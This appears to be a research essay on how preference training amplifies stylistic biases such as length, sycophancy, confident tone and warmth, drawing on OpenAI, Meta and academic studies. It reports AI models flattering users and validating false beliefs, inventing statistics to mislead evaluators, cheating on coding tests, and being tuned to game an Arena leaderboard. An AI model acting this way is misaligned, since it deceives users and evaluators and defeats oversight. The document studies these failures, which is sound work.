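The judges were OpenAI models simulating human annotators, and they may have had a length bias. But they responded to more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training with the formula, but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the answers on those two datasets grew even longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

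The experiment therefore suggests that models learned little from these rewards that they could not have learned from a reward for length alone, but it is poor evidence that longer answers are worthless. On WebGPT, the reward model identified the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time.

Changing the reinforcement learning stage helped only partly. The researchers tried tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model, penalizing length, and ignoring very long answers. Some runs failed to learn at all, and the rest still produced longer answers than the starting model did.

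### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a preference like this grow. Their subject is agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks. They start from the formula for the optimum of RLHF given earlier. For a single prompt, it implies that

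odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × M₁/M₀,

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one. A reward model would learn this gap under the Bradley–Terry model if annotators chose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would agree, for two starting rates of agreement. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point.

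| β | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 60% |

Strong optimisation makes a slight preference near-universal, as in the earlier example of lists and prose. The effect also depends on how often the model gives a particular answer before training. If a model almost never endorses a particular falsehood, training has very few such answers to reinforce, so amplification is mostly a risk on questions the model already answers inconsistently.

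Real rewards vary within each group, and the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If the model starts evenly split, training with β at 10 raises agreement slightly, to 51%. Stronger optimisation, with β at 1, lowers agreement to 15% because the few high-scoring corrections dominate. Likewise, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can make strong optimisation harmful even when the average reward favours correction. A developer who checks only average scores can therefore mispredict whether training will increase or reduce agreement.

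Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt towards agreement to annotators. Its direction depends on the average log-odds that annotators prefer agreement, across pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, so here too a simple majority can mislead. If annotators prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the flattery there is outrageous, agreement wins 54% of votes overall. But the average log-odds is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so the reward leans towards correction.

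The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

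On most prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. When the researchers tested best-of-n selection separately on the two groups of prompts, sycophancy rose with n where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A reward model that looks sound across a whole dataset can therefore still make answers worse on a third of the prompts.

The reward models were small, and commercial developers' models may do better. Style may also explain part of their bias toward answers written to support the user. Those answers were probably more encouraging and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for this. If so, an encouraging style was enough to make the reward models score false answers above true ones.

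They also derive a correction for prompts that contain a false belief. It subtracts just enough from the reward of agreeing answers to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the table's example, it would subtract 0.1. They didn't train a model with the correction, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model could learn to fool during training.

### The spread of OpenAI's goblins

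The formula treats each prompt separately. If a reward favours some feature on certain prompts, the ideal result changes only the answers to those prompts. But a real model uses the same parameters for every answer, so a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this.

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI received complaints that the model was overfamiliar and began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

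The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions described an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It therefore used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

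The instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of this. OpenAI then looked for a cause in training by having Codex, its coding agent, compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't report the size of this bonus, but the table above shows that it need not have been large.

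OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It then tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The rates themselves could still be far apart. For example, mentions might have tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers and from 0.03% to 0.09% of other answers.

Reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's answers. OpenAI then used some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the habit even without the Nerdy reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

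OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in it. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning these creatures.

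Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced part of this in small open models. They fine-tuned models to mention goblins under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and measured the habit under others. They hypothesised that a model has a default persona that influences all the rest, so a habit spreads further if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

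After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Training with a playful mentor persona confined the habit much more, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between that persona and other prompts. Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience with Nerdy, which was also a playful mentor. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, which hardly changes when a habit triples from a tiny base. They also trained the model directly on examples that mentioned goblins, without reinforcement learning.

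One of their results supports OpenAI's account of reused data. When the researchers taught the goblin habit first with no system prompt and then again under a persona, the gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8, averaged over three personas. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the first round had already spread the habit to every prompt. But the second round also strengthened it about equally under all the prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning data containing a persona's tics may therefore make the next round of persona training leak more into other prompts.

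Zhao and colleagues also largely confined the habit to the training prompt by adding a penalty for changing how the Qwen model answered under its default prompt. With the penalty, goblins appeared in 61% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under the others.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

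OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below an honest one, while the signal from thumbs data scores it 0.6 above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.12 lower overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.04 higher, so training pushes towards flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, and it called this explanation an early assessment.

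The source of the thumbs data may have made matters worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is likely to share any misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but people who press the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT are judging answers to their own prompts. Another reason, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the episode, is that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

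OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so this one was likely to share the new reward's bias and couldn't check it independently.

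OpenAI's expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off or were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. The testers' complaint about tone turned out to concern what the model was telling people, which is a practical reason not to treat such complaints as cosmetic.

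### A model tuned for Arena voters

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025) announced the release of Llama 4 Maverick and reported an Arena score of 1417. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described this version as optimised for conversation, and that Arena had no specific rule against customised entries.

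*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on Arena, and fifth with style control. The released version, which Arena added a few days later, ranked 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

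Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning. If so, the gap of 30 places between the two versions roughly measures how much such tuning could raise a model's rank. The measure is rough because many models had nearly equal scores, so a difference of a few points could move a model many places.

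Style control removed only three of those places. At the time, it didn't adjust for tone or emoji, which also helped the experimental model's rank. The rest of the gap could reflect a more appealing personality or real improvements in conversation.

Meta also had many chances to learn what voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists more than a dozen private test models on Arena whose responses identified them as Meta's. Choosing the version that wins the most votes is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and it favours whatever voters reward, including style, even before any further training.

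### Harmless habits, wasted length and lost accuracy

These cases did different amounts of damage, and the goblins were mainly an irritation. OpenAI says that a single goblin in an answer could be harmless or even charming. Its account includes no sign that goblins made answers wrong, though it reports no test of accuracy either. The way the habit spread should worry developers more. When Zhao and colleagues taught the Qwen model to cheat on coding tests under the "helpful assistant" prompt, it cheated 69% of the time there and just as often under other prompts.

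The clearest example of wasted length is Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model. Ordinary RLHF produced answers of 230 tokens that beat the starting model 58% of the time, while training on the length formula produced answers of 118 tokens that beat it 56% of the time. The judges didn't compare the two directly, but the extra 112 tokens seem to have added very little. Such padding takes up readers' time and uses more computing. The experimental Maverick's long answers may have been wasteful in the same way, but we can't tell from a high rank how much of their content voters found useful.

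The GPT-4o update did more serious harm, since validating a false belief or a rash plan makes an answer worse in substance. OpenAI gave no accuracy figures, so the size of the loss is unknown. In the experiments by Feuer and colleagues described earlier, preference training raised an LLM judge's scores while knowledge scores fell by one to two points. Researchers have found larger losses after training models to sound warm. Human evaluators may not catch such losses, because RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

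Meta found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could constrain a model too tightly, leaving it less able to explore during reinforcement learning and less accurate in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore kept both stages light for the released Maverick. A drop in accuracy after preference training may come from this kind of constraint, which doesn't depend on style, rather than from a reward for polish.

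Balancing preference data for length can shorten a model's answers without making them less preferred, but it doesn't always work. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then repeated RLHF. The new model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after ordinary RLHF, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, the balanced model won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one, and on WebGPT balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. The researchers also measured preference rather than correctness, so even the Stack result doesn't prove that the shorter answers were as accurate.

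Two results described earlier do include measures of accuracy. Olmo 3.1 Instruct improved in mathematics and coding as well as chat after preference training, though that training taught much more than style. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is easier to interpret because it targeted a single feature. The only measured harm was a slight drop in coding performance.

Like DeepSeek's reward, Singhal and colleagues' length formula has a maximum, because a model can't increase its reward by writing past the target length. A reward model that adds a little for every extra paragraph has no maximum.

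## How tone and clarity change what readers believe

Padding wastes readers' time, but they can spot it more easily than they can notice that a confident tone or a kind word has changed what they believe. Scoring style separately from content makes most sense if a writer can change an answer's style without changing its message, which isn't possible for some kinds of style.

### Confidence as a claim

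Removing a hedge changes what an answer claims and can change what the reader does. Someone who reads "The last train leaves at 11:40" may stay for another drink, while someone who reads "I think the last train leaves at 11:40" will probably check the timetable. If a model is right about departure times in only 60% of cases, leaving out the hedge misleads the reader about how far to trust the answer, even when the train does leave at 11:40.

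OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because confidence improves a right answer but makes a wrong one worse, no single level of confidence is good style for every question. The spec's rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when a mistake would be costly. By default, the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and leave out percentages.

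OpenAI makes this advice a guideline, like its rules on tone, but its firmer rule against lying also requires the model to be open about how confident it is. The model might therefore hedge less with a user who seems to like brisk replies, but it shouldn't present a guess as a fact.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, treats confidence as part of honesty. Claude should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. It also should not hedge everything, because giving a deliberately vague answer to placate someone counts as a failure of honesty. The same passage forbids creating false impressions through framing, selective emphasis or technically true statements.

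Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It could say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. Both statements may be true, but the owner could still come away believing that they couldn't have done anything. An annotator comparing a gentle reply with a blunt one would have to judge the impression each leaves, as well as whether each sentence is true.

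### What people miss when an answer sounds sure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

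| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. Some of the real difference arose because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. The researchers' figures are also rough, since they sampled 300 answers across five instructions and found at most about 15 factual errors for each. Still, it is hard to explain why the crowdworkers found the opposite pattern unless tone affected what they noticed.

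A different group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that people reward the tone. In HUMAINE, though, voters slightly marked down answers whose confidence matched the evidence, and Kimi K2's developers admit that their rubric may favour confident answers.

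A calculation shows how unnoticed errors can undo a ranking like OpenAI's. Suppose judges give 1 point to a confident right answer, 0.8 to a hedged right one, −0.5 to a hedged wrong one and −2 to a confident wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average scores are

sounding sure: p − 2(1 − p)

hedging: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p)

A confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above about 88%. If judges notice one error in five and score the rest as if they were right, a confident wrong answer averages 0.4 and a hedged wrong one 0.54, so confidence raises the expected score whenever p is above 41%.

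The crowdworkers' counts suggest that people also notice errors more often in cautious answers. If judges catch half of the errors in hedged answers but only a tenth of those in confident ones, a hedged wrong answer averages a score of 0.15 and a confident wrong one 0.7. Confident answers then score higher on average, whatever the value of p. A model trained on these scores would learn never to hedge, even though the judges applied the ranking faithfully to every error they saw.

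A reward that doesn't measure confidence can still change how confident a model sounds. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalising a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for longer responses made it express more confidence, while its answers to open-ended trivia questions became less accurate.

### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions that a language model had answered, along with the model's explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

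The researchers also extracted the probability each model assigned to its answer being right, which readers couldn't see. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher probability only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

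In a second experiment, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Each one described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in a long version, a short version or a bare statement of about nine words. The median long version had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Readers trusted the bare statements least and the long explanations most. But the longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

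Readers trusted answers hedged with "I am not sure" less than those hedged with "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, so it doesn't show that a developer could train a model to hedge this well.

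Knowing better when to trust the model also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Most had no expertise in the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look elsewhere. People's overconfidence in the models may also have been unusually large, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to more reliable chatbots would have expected better.

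One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to change how confident an answer sounds without changing its content. Asked what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers had it say that it wasn't sure, it explained that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

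### Training against judges who can't check

If readers trust good arguments for wrong answers, training on their approval could teach a model to write such arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in two tasks.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which option was right. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one. A program earned a reward during training if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot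 study had mostly written simple tests.

The table shows how often the evaluators accepted a wrong answer as right.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending option B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator said an answer was correct because of statistics that the model had made up. The invented statistics are a fault of substance, but any writing teacher would praise the consistency.

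In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Since the model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could do little except make the argument sound more plausible.

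Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Arena votes, using the full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt telling it to reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were missing part of their text, and suggested that a tight limit on program length could have encouraged dense code.

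In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting long text is common in training. They add that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

That defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to what can happen when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to recognise a right answer. The study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Some real annotation does fit these conditions, for example when a person without legal training grades advice on a visa application. Despite the critique, the human results are still evidence about readers, who accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers once the arguments for them were consistent and seemed well supported.

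### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Warmth looks safer to reward than confidence, because a sentence like "I'm sorry you're having a hard week" contains no claims about medicine or history. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model can learn to be warmer without changing how accurate it is. They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

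The researchers then asked the models factual questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

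Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result.

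*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested two models that were instructed to be warm without further training. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other, though the effect was less consistent than with fine-tuning.

The researchers' definition of warmth included empathy, informal wording, words like "we", and validating language. Telling people that their feelings make sense is close to telling them that they are right. In the experiment, this combination reduced accuracy, but a model trained only to be friendly might have lost less.

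Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the fine-tuning data instead. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source, nearly ten times as many, and trained three models on three versions of them. One kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and the last fitted the tone to the topic. Averaging their results over the three models gives these rates of correct answers:

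| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

The warm models lost accuracy, but models trained on replies that had not been made warmer lost about as much. Warmth itself does not seem to have reduced accuracy on these tests.

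This is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and got little or no worse. The larger dataset may have done so much general damage that it hid any effect of tone. Or the cold rewrites may have improved on the original replies by getting to the point. Each study lacks the comparison that would help explain the other's result, since Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train on unaltered replies and Shi and colleagues didn't train on cold ones.

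Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that was warm throughout, and another that was direct for mathematics, firm where users invited agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This time the warm models stayed within two points of the originals on common misconceptions. But their average honesty score fell from 50% to 35% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. With the tone fitted to the task, the score was 52%.

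The paper's results suggest that warmth is part of the problem, at least when a model applies it everywhere. The evidence is mixed, because in the first experiment the warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original replies. The firm replies may have differed from the warm ones in content as well as tone.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also ask whether the harm comes from empathy or from the way researchers build the data. They report that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful output, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in how often their models refused a standard set of harmful requests. To fix this, Cheung and Yang rewrite the user's side of the conversation to make the user disagreeable, and pair it with warm, calming replies. The model is then trained on examples of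 warmth towards someone it isn't getting along with.

A developer can probably make a model warmer without making it less truthful, but can't assume that rewriting replies in a kinder tone will keep it truthful. People who are upset and already believe something false are the most likely to be misled, and a benchmark of plain questions won't reveal the problem.

### When clarity helps readers find mistakes

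The best evidence for rewarding clarity comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The weaker model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The stronger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The researchers repeated the process over several rounds, so the verifier kept learning from the prover's latest misleading solutions.

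As a model was trained to write solutions that are easy to check, people with little time judged its helpful solutions more accurately, even though no human rated clarity during training. Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. People also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions, showing that a model can learn to write well in support of a wrong answer.

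The programming task in the study by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After training, the model's incorrect programs had a more tangled structure and fewer helper functions, which split code into named pieces. The students couldn't easily follow the logic, so they relied on running their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program from the original model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's full tests, but its clear layout let students find the mistake quickly. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 26.8%, but students believed it was correct. The damaged training setup may have contributed to the tangled code, but the code still misled the students.

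Simple language alone helped readers less. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical language, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers themselves found errors somewhat more often in the simple answers, so simplicity didn't seem to help people catch them.

These results are consistent if clarity helps by giving readers something to check. A solution to a school mathematics problem lays out steps that a reader who knows arithmetic can test. An explanation of a trivia answer mostly adds facts that the reader doesn't know either, which may be why the longer explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues raised only trust.

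### Which kinds of style can be false

One test of whether a stylistic choice belongs with the content is whether it could be wrong about the world. Expressed confidence, praise and reassurance all could be. If someone who has cheated on a partner asks whether the partner will forgive them, "I'm sure she will" is a prediction, and OpenAI's Model Spec gives a similar reply as an example of an unacceptable white lie. Emphasis is harder to classify, because an answer that puts a minor benefit in its first line and a serious risk in its last can mislead people without containing a false sentence.

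People can draw conclusions from features of an answer that aren't true or false, such as its layout, friendliness and clarity. For example, a longer explanation made people trust an answer more. Checking every sentence for truth won't reveal that effect.

A developer who wants a model to express confidence honestly should therefore score confidence together with correctness, as NVIDIA's guidelines do. Developers can score clarity separately, but asking people how clear an answer seems is a weak way to measure it. It would be better to show people clearer and less clear versions of both right and wrong answers, and see which versions help them tell right from wrong.

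## Whether style can be removed from a reward model without damage

Better ratings would help a developer build the next reward model, but the current one may already favour long, confident or heavily formatted answers. Researchers have tried to repair such models by changing the preference data, the model's design, the training objective or the finished model. Most repairs weaken the preference they target. The damage they do is harder to measure, because length and layout make some answers better and training may shift to another feature of style once longer answers no longer score higher.

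### Balancing the data

A developer can select training pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and rated, and the longer answer won in 66% of its test pairs. To balance 100 such pairs by deletion, a developer would have to discard 32 in which the longer answer won. Some of those answers won because they were more complete, so the reward model would lose evidence about completeness as well as length.

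This may be why Singhal and colleagues got the uneven results from balancing described earlier. Adding data can instead overcorrect. After Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs, their reward models chose lists less often than people do.

### A second output for length

*ODIN* introduces a reward model with two outputs, which read the same internal representation of an answer. One output, L, should absorb the influence of length, leaving the other, Q, to measure quality. During training, the sum of Q and L has to predict which answer people chose. The developer then discards L and uses only Q for reinforcement learning. Slightly simplified, training minimises

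ranking loss + |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length) + |w_Q · w_L|

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with Q + L as the score. The two correlation terms train Q to be uncorrelated with the number of tokens and L to be strongly correlated with it. In the last term, w_Q and w_L are the weights that map the representation to Q and L, and their product is zero when they are orthogonal.

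The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They then trained language models with Q and compared them with models trained on an ordinary reward minus a length penalty. When both kinds of model wrote answers of similar length, eight college students preferred the answers from the models trained with Q. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

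But the separation was far from complete. When people had chosen the longer answer, the ordinary reward model also scored it higher 86.8% of the time, and the two-output model did so 82.4% of the time. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the two models scored it higher only 39.3% and 45.4% of the time, both worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the correlation term pools answers to many prompts, so a score can have no overall correlation with length and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Votes for shorter answers may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to length.

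### A length penalty in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to redesign, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the objective. They subtract α points for every token, which turns the RLHF objective into

average reward − α × length − β × distance from the starting model.

The optimal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp((r(y) − α|y|)/β), where |y| is the number of tokens. Solving for the reward gives

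r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + α|y| + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves this training loss for a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l:

−log sigmoid(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) + α(|w| − |l|))

The length penalty has a plus sign because the added term attributes part of a longer answer's win to its length, which leaves the model less to learn from that pair. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. At the start of training, when both log ratios are zero, the formula gives the chosen answer a 62% chance of winning, so the pair changes the model less than it would in ordinary DPO, where the chance starts at 50%. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, its chance starts at 38% and the pair changes the model more.

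Park and colleagues tested the penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In Anthropic's conversation data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The penalty brought the lengths much closer to the starting model's, with no statistically significant change in how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. Raising β, which keeps the model nearer its starting point, also shortens answers. But at the same average length, the models trained with the penalty had higher win rates, by close to 20% for conversation and 15% for summaries.

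The penalty is the same for every token, though, whether the user wanted one word or an essay.

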